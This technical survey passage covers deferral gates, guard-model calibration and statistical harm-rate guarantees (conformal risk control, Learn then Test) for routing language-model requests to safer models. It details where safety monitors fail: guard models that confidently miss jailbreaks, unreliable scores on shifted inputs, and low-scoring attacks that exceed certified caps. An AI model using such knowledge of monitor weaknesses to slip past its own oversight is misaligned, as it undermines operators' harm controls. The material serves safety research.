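An expert who is always right corresponds to $s=0.5$, but a softmax can produce any share between 0 and 1. If $s=0.6$, the implied probability that the expert is right is 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick identified this flaw and note that it doesn't make the loss inconsistent, since the system only compares shares. The flaw matters when someone uses the estimated probability itself, for example to subtract a penalty for deferring or to tell a user how reliable the expert is.

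In a test on CIFAR-10 images, a simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these values down to 1 makes them valid probabilities, but it implies that the expert is certain to be right on those images, when its accuracy was at most 75% on any class. The expected calibration error (ECE) after rounding was 7.58%.

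The formula also magnifies errors. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the correct share is about 0.444. A network that outputs 0.494 instead implies an accuracy of about 98%, so an error of 0.05 in the share becomes an error of 0.18 in the estimated accuracy. Using $s$ directly as the estimate is worse, because even a perfect expert then appears to be right only half the time. With an expert who was perfect on seven of the ten classes, this shortcut had an ECE of 37%.

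One-vs-all training avoids the flaw by giving the expert's accuracy its own yes-or-no question. The score $g_\perp$ becomes a probability through

$$\hat a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_\perp}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1 and equals $a$ at the minimum. In the CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the ECE to 3.01%. The disadvantage is that the estimated label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the flaw to the symmetry of the original loss, not to the softmax. The loss treats "defer" as interchangeable with the labels, but the label probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1. They proved that every loss of this form with the same symmetry leads to an estimate of the expert's accuracy that has no upper limit,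 or to a patched version of such an estimate, like the rounded one above.

Their repair computes the label probabilities with an ordinary softmax over the $K$ labels and uses a different formula for the expert:

$$\hat a=\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k}-\max_k e^{g_k}}.$$

Let $D=e^{g_\perp}$, let $M$ be the largest of the label terms $e^{g_k}$, and let $R$ be the sum of the other label terms. The expert's estimated accuracy is $D/(D+R)$, and the probability of the most likely label is $M/(M+R)$. Both have the form $t/(t+R)$, which increases with $t$, so the expert's estimated accuracy exceeds the most likely label's probability exactly when "defer" has the highest score. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The label terms can be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so $R=0.4$, and $D=1.6$ gives an estimate of $1.6/2.0=0.8$.

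Cao and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the estimates of the expert's accuracy, with estimates above 1 set to 1. On CIFAR-100, the expert had the stated accuracy on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40.

| Task | "Defer" class | One-vs-all | Repaired softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% accurate expert | 11.1% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 75% accurate expert | 18.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
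| Hate speech | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-16H | 22.9% | 11.6% | 8.1% |

The repaired softmax also deferred far less. With the 94% accurate expert, it deferred about 15% of the images and had an error rate of 19.3%, while the "defer"-class loss deferred about 60% and had an error rate of 18.7%. The difference in error rates is within the noise of five runs. The lower deferral rate could matter more to an operator than the better estimates. The researchers also proved that a small excess surrogate loss keeps the classifier's own error close to the minimum, so the classifier should remain usable on the inputs it defers.

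This flaw doesn't arise when a gate for two fixed language models uses the two-stage logistic loss, because the gate then has only one score. But the best value of that score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' costs, so it doesn't determine the difference between them. The medication question's score of 0.41 corresponds to a ratio of 1.5, which fits costs of 1.05 and 0.70 but also costs of 0.0105 and 0.0070. An operator who expects to later add a fee for deferring needs the difference. A model can learn it by predicting $c_0-c_1$ with a squared-error loss, which is lowest when the prediction equals the average difference for each request.

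### How well guard models are calibrated

Heuristic gates often use a guard model's score. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on twelve datasets of prompts and answers. The paper rescaled each guard's probabilities for its two verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so that they added up to 1.

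The average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on answers. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several guards, including Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On most datasets, the Llama-Guard models also missed harm more often than they raised false alarms. On one set of prompts, Llama-Guard3 missed 34.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones. A gate built on such a guard would leave many dangerous requests with the primary model, and its scores would be of little use in spotting these errors.

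Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts. The guards' ECE was 34.9% to 69.3% on these prompts, compared with 12.1% to 30.8% on the answers to them. The researchers suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the answers do. If so, a gate that waits for a draft answer has a more reliable score as well as more information.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the answer. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. Each group had only 33 to 69 answers, so the figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. On answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2, most guards had an ECE of zero, because the attacks had failed and clear refusals are easy to classify. A gate that uses one guard to compare two models' answers could therefore have accurate scores for a cautious safety model's answers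 and misleading scores for the primary model's.

The guards also gave odd scores to inputs with almost no content. When the prompt was a single space, the probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4% for one guard to 99.5% for another. Replacing the space with the word "unsafe" lowered Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%. In another test, the researchers replaced every answer with a space, which can't be harmful. Llama-Guard3 gave these empty answers a 62.9% chance of being safe after harmless prompts but only 16.4% after harmful ones, so its score depended largely on the prompt. This is a particular problem for estimating the advantage of deferring, because both models answer the same prompt. If the prompt dominates both scores, the difference between them will be too small.

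### Correcting a guard's scores

*Temperature scaling* divides a model's raw scores by a constant $T$ chosen on labelled data. A $T$ above 1 makes every verdict less confident. *Contextual calibration* requires no labels and divides each verdict's probability by the probability the guard assigns to that verdict when the input has no content, such as a space. The table shows the average ECE, in per cent, before and after each correction.

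| Guard model | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Answers: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

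The gains are small, and contextual calibration greatly increased calibration error in several cases. WildGuard, for example, rates a single space as 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 199, and any prompt it had rated more than 0.5% likely to be harmful now counts as harmful. This reduced the ECE to 0.2% on a dataset that contained only harmful prompts but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on one that was mostly harmless. A third method, which estimates a guard's bias from its average verdict on unlabelled inputs, worsened every guard's calibration on prompts.

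Temperature scaling may have helped so little because Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on one dataset and applied it to all the others. When they fitted it on 100 examples from the target dataset's own training data, Llama-Guard's ECE on that dataset's prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature from the other dataset. An operator may therefore improve calibration more by fitting $T$ on a hundred labelled requests from its own traffic than on a large public benchmark.

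But a temperature can't change a verdict. If a guard confidently calls jailbreaks safe and is usually wrong, temperature scaling can at best lower its confidence to 50%. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the score, which can push the confidence below 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two on the science questions of the ARC benchmark. The ECE of Gemma3-1B, a small language model, fell from 68.7% to 26.2% with a temperature and to 3.0% with Platt scaling. The paper's results also give a reason not to rely on ECE. A larger model, Gemma3-12B, answered 89.2% of the questions correctly, but its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, which no rescaling can fix.

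Newer guard models are not always better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 8.8% for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. The figure for Llama Guard 3 is well below the 16.1% and 24.0% in the table, probably because the datasets were different. An ECE measured on other data is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a guard will be in a particular product.

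### Cascades of guard models

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested whether calibration helps decide which verdicts to defer. A small guard judges every input, and the system passes uncertain cases to a larger guard. The experiments covered 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. Before correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 6% to 28%. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and *isotonic regression*, which maps scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases, brought it below 2.5% in most cases.

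A cascade from a guard with two billion parameters to one with eight billion came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and used 55% less compute. If compute is proportional to size, running the small guard on every input takes 25% of the larger guard's compute, and the remaining 20% is enough to defer about a fifth of the inputs. The cascade defers based only on the small guard's uncertainty, which works if the large guard is rarely worse than the small one. This may not be true of a safety model that writes answers.

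Poor calibration can also cause unnecessary deferrals. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small guard with and without a calibration term in its loss, then used development data to choose a confidence threshold for each version. With the term, the guard classified about three quarters of the test inputs itself, close to the intended share. Without it, the guard classified only about two fifths and passed the rest to a reviewer. The uncalibrated version scored well on the cases it kept, but mostly because those were easy, so accuracy on those cases alone would have hidden the problem.

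### Gatekeeper: training the first model's confidence

Instead of correcting the scores afterwards, an operator can fine-tune the first model to be less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, introduced a loss called *Gatekeeper* for this purpose:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{corr}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{incorr}}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on examples the small model gets right. The second applies to examples it gets wrong and pushes its prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. For language models, each token counts as an example. After training, the system defers when the small model's highest probability is too low or, for text, when the average entropy of its token predictions is too high.

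The researchers scored deferral on a scale where 0 is no better than deferring at random and 1 means deferring exactly the inputs that the small model gets wrong. With Gemma models of two and seven billion parameters, Gatekeeper improved this score about sevenfold on the easier ARC questions and tenfold on the harder ones. Because the score can't exceed 1, the untuned model must have scored at most about 0.14 on the easier questions and 0.10 on the harder ones, which is hardly better than deferring at random. Prompting the model to express less confidence, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably help.

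A low $\alpha$ improved deferral but made the small model less accurate. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) measured the effect on the whole system at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7.

| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10: system accuracy | Deferral score | CIFAR-100: system accuracy | Deferral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.4% | 0.861 | 68.7% | 0.986 |
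| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.743 | 72.9% | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 92.2% | 0.686 | 74.4% | 0.667 |

The settings of $\alpha$ with the best deferral scores had the worst accuracy, so choosing $\alpha$ by deferral score would have meant picking the least accurate system in the table. On CIFAR-10, the system with $\alpha=0.1$ was even less accurate than the untuned small model alone, at 75.2%.

When Mitra and colleagues then added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the deferral score fell from 0.686 to about 0.35. The large model was still much more accurate than the small one, and better deferral could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy. When the images degraded gradually over a sequence of frames, the small model made more mistakes, but the deferral rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. Jailbreaks could have a similar effect on a safety gate, because they also give the first model inputs unlike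 its training data.

Two features of Gatekeeper limit its use for safety. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, so deferring to the large model can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The loss treats each token as right or wrong, but harm has to be judged over the whole answer.

### Rare harm and average calibration

ECE weights each bin by its number of predictions, and most requests to a chatbot are harmless. Suppose that 1% of requests have a true harm risk of 20% but a score of only 2%, and that all other requests have a risk of 0.05% and an exact score. The ECE is then 0.18%, which looks excellent, even though the misjudged requests produce about four fifths of all harmful answers.

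Most guards in the calibrated cascade reached an ECE of 2.5%, which is also large compared with the thresholds a safety gate may need. With a harm penalty of 50, the gate in the three-request example had to distinguish a risk of 0.02 from one of 0.01. An average error of 2.5 percentage points is more than twice that difference, and it does not measure how accurate the low scores are.

To check calibration near the gate's decision threshold, the operator has to count the harmful answers among requests with scores close to it. If $k$ of the graded answers are harmful and harm is rare, the relative standard error of the estimated risk is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A relative standard error of 20% therefore requires 25 harmful answers, and 10% requires 100. At a true risk of 2%, finding 100 takes about 5,000 graded answers.

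Deciding whether a risk of 0.02 is really above a threshold of 0.013 is somewhat easier. About 1,600 graded answers, 32 of them harmful, would bring the standard error down to half of the gap. But for the same number of answers, the relative error is larger for a safer model, because fewer of its answers are harmful. The safety model's harm risk on the medication question was 0.004, so 1,600 of its answers would contain only about six harmful ones, and the relative error would be about 40%.

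If requests near the threshold make up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need 160,000 requests to contain 1,600 of them. Selecting requests by score avoids most of this grading. The operator must still grade some low-scoring requests, because dangerous ones with wrongly low scores would otherwise never enter the sample.

Recalibration is also least reliable where harmful examples are scarce. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) notes that isotonic regression tends to overfit when there are few labels, while Platt scaling assumes a straight-line relationship that may not hold. On a safety gate's data, Platt scaling would fit its line mostly to the many harmless requests and extend it to the harmful ones. The scores may also be too coarse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before its verdict and gives 99.8% of inputs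 a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless inputs, this guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful ones.

Benchmarks add a further error because they contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic. Suppose a score is calibrated on a benchmark where half of the requests are harmful, but only 1% of an operator's traffic is. If the harmful and harmless requests in the traffic each resemble those in the benchmark, the odds of harm at any score are 99 times lower in the traffic. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a probability of harm of about 8%, and a score of 0.5 to 1%. An operator who knows both rates can correct for this, but the rate of harmful requests in the traffic changes whenever attackers become more or less active.

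## Statistical guarantees from held-out data

To keep a harm rate under a cap, an operator can grade the answers to a sample of prompts not used to train the gate, then measure how much harm each threshold would have let through. But a threshold can look safe on the sample by luck, and the methods below differ in how they account for this.

### A cap that holds on average

Suppose that a higher score means more risk and that the gate keeps a prompt with the primary model when its score $s(x)$ is at most $t$. Assume for now that the safety model never does harm. If $h_i$ is 1 when the primary model's answer to prompt $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, the loss on that prompt is

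$$L_i(t)=h_i\,\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)\le t].$$

*CORA* (2026) uses this loss for an agent that operates a phone, where the harm is an unsafe action that the agent carries out. *Conformal risk control*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for any bounded loss that shrinks as a system becomes stricter, picks the largest threshold that satisfies

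$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(t)+1\Big)\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of graded prompts and $\alpha$ is the cap. The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most $\alpha$.

The proof starts with the threshold the operator would choose if the next prompt were graded too. This is the largest threshold at which harmful answers on kept prompts make up at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ prompts, and it doesn't depend on the order of the prompts. If all of them are independent draws from one distribution, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its chance of being a kept prompt with a harmful answer is at most $\alpha$. The operator doesn't have the last grade, so the "+1" in the formula counts the next prompt as a kept prompt with a harmful answer. This makes the real threshold at least as strict as the hypothetical one. A stricter threshold can't add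 harm, so the bound holds for the real threshold too.

The proof requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the prompts is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but 1,000 prompts from 50 long conversations are not 1,000 independent draws. Deliberately oversampling high-scoring prompts also invalidates the guarantee unless the operator corrects for it with weights.

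With 1,000 calibration prompts and a cap of 1%, the condition is $(k+1)/1001\le 0.01$, where $k$ is the number of harmful answers on kept prompts. The gate may therefore let through at most nine harmful answers. Suppose the primary model answered 17 of the prompts harmfully, about the rate in the three-request example. The operator sorts the prompts from lowest to highest score and sets the threshold just below the score of the tenth prompt with a harmful answer.

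Halving every score would halve the threshold and leave every decision unchanged, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. Even random scores would satisfy the cap, but the gate would have to defer about 44% of the traffic. With a perfect ranking, it would need to defer only the eight riskiest prompts. The quality of the scores therefore affects only how many unneeded deferrals the gate makes.

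*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the bound is an average over the next prompt and over the calibration sample. An operator draws only one sample, so the bound does not guarantee a low harm rate for the threshold they get. If harm rises smoothly with the threshold, about 46% of samples of this size lead to a threshold with a true harm rate above 1%, and one sample in ten leads to a rate above about 1.4%. Other samples lead to lower rates, which keep the average within the bound.

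### When the safety model can also do harm

If the safety model can fail, the loss has a second term:

$$L_i(t)=h_i^P\,\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)\le t]+h_i^S\,\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)>t].$$

Here $h_i^P$ and $h_i^S$ mark harmful answers from the primary and safety models. Deferring a prompt now adds harm if only the safety model's answer is harmful, so the last step of the proof fails. Another condition of the theorem, that the strictest setting must meet the cap on every prompt, fails too. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise as the system becomes stricter, their method may give an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

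They suggest replacing each loss with the worst value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. For a gate, this means counting every harmful answer from the safety model, even on prompts the gate leaves to the primary model. In the three-request example, the safety model would give about nine harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. Those alone would use up the whole allowance, and the condition on the strictest setting would still fail.

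*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees that depend on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one calibration example is added or removed. The bound for general losses is loose. With 1,000 prompts and 101 evenly spaced thresholds, it adds about 7.5 percentage points to the cap. It also assumes that some setting has zero loss, which a fixed refusal could provide but a fallible safety model can't.

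### A cap that holds with high probability

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not assume that stricter settings are safer, and its guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence rather than on average. It treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator first fixes a list of thresholds. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the true harm rate is above $\alpha$.

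The next step is to calculate a p-value for each threshold. If the system would have given $k$ harmful answers to the $n$ prompts, from either model, the p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer when the true rate is exactly $\alpha$:

$$p=P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le k\big).$$

With 1,000 prompts and a 1% cap on the rate of harmful answers, five harmful answers give a p-value of 0.066 and six give 0.129. If the operator accepts a 10% chance of error ($\delta=0.1$), a threshold passes only if it results in five or fewer harmful answers.

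Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so the last step corrects for this. The *Bonferroni correction* divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. *Fixed-sequence testing* instead tests them in an order chosen without looking at the calibration data, usually from the safest to the riskiest, and stops at the first failure. It can use the full $\delta$ for each test, because approving any unsafe threshold requires the first unsafe one in the sequence to pass, and that happens with probability at most $\delta$.

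| Method, with 1,000 prompts and a 1% cap | Harmful answers allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, harmless safety model | 9 | Average harm at most 1% |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 5 | Harm at most 1%, with 90% confidence |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni over 100 thresholds | 1 | Harm at most 1%, with 90% confidence |

The confidence level applies to all the approved thresholds at once, so the operator can use the same data to pick the most helpful one. The operator can also cap two rates together, such as harm and unneeded deferrals, by giving each threshold the larger of its two p-values. Both methods bound only the harm that graders detect. If graders miss half of the harm, the true rate may be as high as 2% when the certified limit is 1%.

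When no threshold qualifies, Learn then Test returns none, while conformal risk control uses the strictest setting, which may still exceed the cap if the safety model is fallible. A safe threshold can also fail to qualify if there is too little data. Even if no answers are harmful, the binomial test requires 230 prompts to certify a cap of 1% at 90% confidence, and 2,302 for a cap of 0.1%.

A small safety margin causes the same trouble. In the three-request example, the lowest achievable harm rate is 0.93%, just under the 1% cap. A sample of 1,000 graded prompts would certify a system with that rate only about one time in ten, and raising the chance to one in two would take roughly 37,000. The operator could instead refuse some requests outright or find a better safety model, and either would probably be cheaper than the grading.

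### Conformal Arbitrage

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, a NeurIPS paper, apply conformal risk control to a Primary model that can hand over to a more conservative Guardian. Both give a score to each answer in a fixed list. The gate keeps every answer $a$ whose Primary score $p(x,a)$ is within $\lambda$ of the highest:

$$C_\lambda(x)=\{a: p(x,a)\ge \max_{a'}p(x,a')-\lambda\}.$$

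If only one answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian picks from the shortlist. Whether the system defers therefore depends on the gap between the Primary's two best scores, and it defers more often when $\lambda$ is larger.

The loss is the Guardian's score for its favourite answer on the full list minus its score for its favourite on the shortlist:

$$L(\lambda)=\max_a g(x,a)-\max_{a\in C_\lambda(x)}g(x,a).$$

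This measures risk relative to the Guardian rather than the truth. Lengthening the shortlist never increases the loss, and a complete shortlist reduces it to zero, so the conditions of conformal risk control hold by construction. But the loss doesn't count the Guardian's own mistakes. If a safety model does harm on 0.93% of prompts, a 1% cap on extra harm allows a total of 1.93%. A relative cap has the advantage of not counting jailbreaks that succeed against both models, which fits the principle that deferring such prompts is pointless.

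The first test used 684 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with four answers each. GPT-4.1 nano was the Primary and the larger GPT-4.1 the Guardian. Overman and Bayati set the Guardian's score to 1 for its top answer if that answer was correct, and to 0 for every other answer. A budget of 0.10 therefore allows accuracy to fall at most ten percentage points below the Guardian's, on average. In each of 30 random splits, they used 400 questions for calibration and 284 for testing. They compared the results with those of a router that picked a model at random, at the same average cost.

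| Budget | Accuracy | Questions sent to Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 | – |
| 0.25 | 62.1% | 27.7% | $0.19 | −1.1 |
| 0.20 | 67.2% | 34.3% | $0.23 | +1.9 |
| 0.15 | 71.4% | 44.9% | $0.30 | +2.9 |
| 0.10 | 76.6% | 62.1% | $0.41 | +3.1 |
| 0.05 | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.52 | +1.6 |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 | – |

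Accuracy stayed within every budget, but the gains over random routing were small, partly because the Guardian's shortlist sometimes left out the right answer. When the Guardian could choose from all four answers, accuracy at the loosest budget rose from 62.1% to 68.7%, which was 4.6 points better than random routing. This setup is closer to real deferral, where the safety model writes its own answer. With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini as the Primary and a budget of 0.025, the system matched the Guardian's accuracy while calling it on 41% of the questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the difference from random routing ranged from −0.5 to +1.8 points.

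The safety test used PKU-SafeRLHF, which pairs prompts with two answers that people have rated for helpfulness and safety. Overman and Bayati kept 3,552 difficult cases in which the more helpful answer was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the Primary and scored answers only for helpfulness. The Guardian was a rule that picked the answer people had rated as less severe, so it was a perfect safety judge by definition. The loss was the extra severity of the chosen answer, on a scale from 0 to 3.

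The Primary alone had an average extra severity of 0.676. With a budget of 0.30, this fell to 0.245, and the system called the Guardian on 71.7% of prompts. Measured severity was within the budget at every setting. At the 0.30 budget, the system chose the more helpful answer 32.5% of the time, 3.7 points more often than random routing with the same severity. But the Primary alone chose the more helpful answer only 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so its scores were a weak basis for routing.

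The experiment shows that the cap works when the Guardian has the right labels, but it doesn't test what happens when a safety model misjudges harm. Overman and Bayati note that free text would need its own loss function.

### Certified routing to a cheaper model

Two 2026 papers present methods that measure failures against correct answers and choose between two models before either runs. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) routes inputs between an accurate model and a simple substitute, using tabular data instead of text. An input counts as safe for the substitute if the substitute's error exceeds the accurate model's by no more than a set tolerance. A logistic regression gate predicts from the input whether it is safe.

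The guarantee limits the failure rate among inputs that the gate sends to the substitute, which is stricter than limiting the rate over all inputs. If a gate sends 100 of 1,000 inputs to the substitute and five fail, those failures are 5% of the inputs sent but only 0.5% of all inputs. The method calculates a *Clopper–Pearson bound*, an exact upper limit on a rate given a count, and looks for a threshold where this bound is at most $\alpha$. At 90% confidence, the bound is 0.8% for no failures in 300 inputs and 15% for ten failures in 100.

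Some gates can't meet the cap at any threshold. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is safe, the gate must send safe inputs to the substitute at least

$$C=\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}$$

times as often as unsafe ones. With 16% safe inputs and a 20% cap, $C$ is 21, and no gate in the experiments came close. For a language model that is safe on 98.3% of prompts, a 1% cap among kept prompts gives a ratio of only about 1.7.

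The experiments covered 35 datasets and six tolerances, with about 300 calibration inputs each. The accurate model was a forest of 1,500 decision trees, and the substitute was a single tree. At the most lenient tolerance and a 20% cap, the gate sent 66% of inputs to the single tree, with an average failure rate of 12%. When the single tree had to beat the forest by a clear margin, the gate sent it no inputs.

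With a 10% cap, the gate found a threshold in 34 of 210 settings, and the measured failure rate exceeded the cap in seven of those 34, or 21%. The guarantee allows errors in 10% of cases, but settings with no approved threshold count as successes, so the comparable error rate is seven out of 210, or about 3%. The 21% is more relevant to an operator who has just received a threshold, although some of those excesses may be noise in the test data.

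The threshold search is also flawed. Uddin and colleagues test thresholds from the most permissive upwards, continue after every failure, and accept the first that passes. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure. Suppose that the gate's scores are useless and the true failure rate is just above 10% at every threshold. If the search tests only two thresholds, one that sends all 300 inputs to the substitute and one that sends the 22 highest-scoring inputs, it wrongly approves a threshold about 15% of the time. Each additional threshold adds another chance of a wrong approval. Starting from a strict threshold with enough inputs and stopping at the first failure would avoid the problem.

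*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, applies the method to language models. The gate is a logistic regression on a numerical representation of the prompt. It chooses between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which costs about 24.5 times as much per query. A failure is a question that Mixtral gets wrong and GPT-4 gets right.

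On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the cap on the failure rate was 30%. The certified gate sent 36.7% of questions to Mixtral and had a failure rate of 28.0%. A threshold tuned on validation data without a statistical margin sent 59.6% and had a failure rate of 31.7%. On MMLU, with a 20% cap, the certified gate sent 90.3% with a failure rate of 19.1%, and the tuned threshold sent 92.6% with a failure rate of 19.6%.

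Uddin and Bauer consider the GSM8K result their key finding, but it is weak evidence against ordinary tuning. It comes from one split of the data, and the tuned gate exceeded the cap by only about one standard error. The paper uses the same upward search and defends it by showing that the failure rate almost always fell as the threshold rose. That pattern doesn't restore the guarantee, because it means an upward search tests the unsafe thresholds first. The caps of 20% and 30% are also far higher than an operator would accept for serious harm, and much lower caps require much more data.

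### Shifted inputs and badly served groups

A shift in the inputs breaks all these guarantees. The possible damage depends on the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The threshold is already fixed when a new prompt arrives, so a distance of 0.01 can raise the expected harm rate by at most one percentage point. That could take the rate from a 1% cap to 2%, for example if 1% of traffic were replaced by a new jailbreak that scored low and always worked.

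If the operator knows how the frequency of each kind of prompt has changed, it can weight the calibration data accordingly, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. The weights can't correct for an update to either language model, or for an attack that was absent from the calibration data.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) measured an ordinary shift between two collections of email. A threshold meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages in one collection flagged 2.1% in the other with scores from the language model BERT, but only 0.6% with scores from Claude. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studied robot failures. A method that always returned a threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks but in at most 21% on new ones. On new tasks, Learn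 then Test met its targets in far more runs and often returned no threshold in the rest, but its formal guarantee no longer applied.

Even without a shift, one group can fare much worse than the average, as the disguised requests did in the three-request example. Suppose 5% of prompts are in a language the gate handles poorly, and the harm rate is 10% for those prompts and 0.5% for the rest. The overall rate is 0.975%, so the system meets a 1% cap. More calibration data from the same mix would only make the operator more confident in this average.

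*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that call tools. A wrong recipient for an email can do far more harm than a wrong word in its body, but a guarantee for the whole call averages the two. The paper gives each type of field its own threshold and risk budget, but pools the rarest types. Similarly, according to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), existing guarantees for whole cascades don't show how much of the accepted error comes from each stage.

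An operator can certify each language separately, but a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about 50 in the badly served language. That is too few to certify a 1% cap by either method, even if none of the answers is harmful. To reach 90% confidence, the operator would need at least 230 prompts in that language, which it could collect directly instead of grading 4,600 random prompts to find them. The operator must also know which groups to check, because no method can guarantee the cap for every possible group without further assumptions about the data.

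## Controlled experiments: when the safety model is wrong

Grading more prompts makes an operator surer of the harm rate, but it can't bring the rate below the minimum set by the safety model's own harmful answers. Suppose the primary model would answer 2% of requests harmfully, the gate defers 90% of these, and the safety model answers 10% of the deferred ones harmfully too. The primary model then answers 0.2% of all requests harmfully because the gate misses them, and the safety model answers another 0.18% harmfully. The total is 0.38%, which a perfect gate would reduce only to 0.2%.

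Let $h$ be the primary model's harm rate, $g$ the share of those cases that the gate catches, and $s$ the safety model's harm rate on the cases caught. The remaining harm is

$$h\,[(1-g)+g\,s].$$

In the example, raising $g$ by one percentage point yields the same gain as lowering $s$ by one point, 0.018% of requests. Improving the gate helps more than improving the safety model when $1-s$ is larger than $g$, and the reverse is true when $1-s$ is smaller than $g$.

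The formula leaves out the harm from unnecessary deferrals. If the gate also defers 5% of the requests that the primary model would have answered safely, and the safety model answers 1% of those harmfully, the total rate of harmful answers rises from 0.38% to about 0.43%.

### Predicting when the expert will help

Pona and colleagues tested the effect of a bad expert by giving the same kind of gate a strong expert and then a weak one. Their system defers only verdicts, in this case on whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to significant harm.

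A safety probe uses the internal activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to score every conversation. A second probe uses the same activations to predict the delegation value, the expert's advantage on that input. The true value depends on the correct label, which the system lacks at run time, so the researchers calculated it in advance for labelled examples and trained the second probe on those. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the system calls the expert and replaces the safety probe's score with the expert's.

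The test data came from four datasets: chats about harm to others, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. Half of the examples in each dataset were high-stakes. The strong expert was Gemma-3-27B, and the weak expert was Llama-3.2-1B itself, prompted for a verdict. The weak expert performed worse than the safety probe on average.

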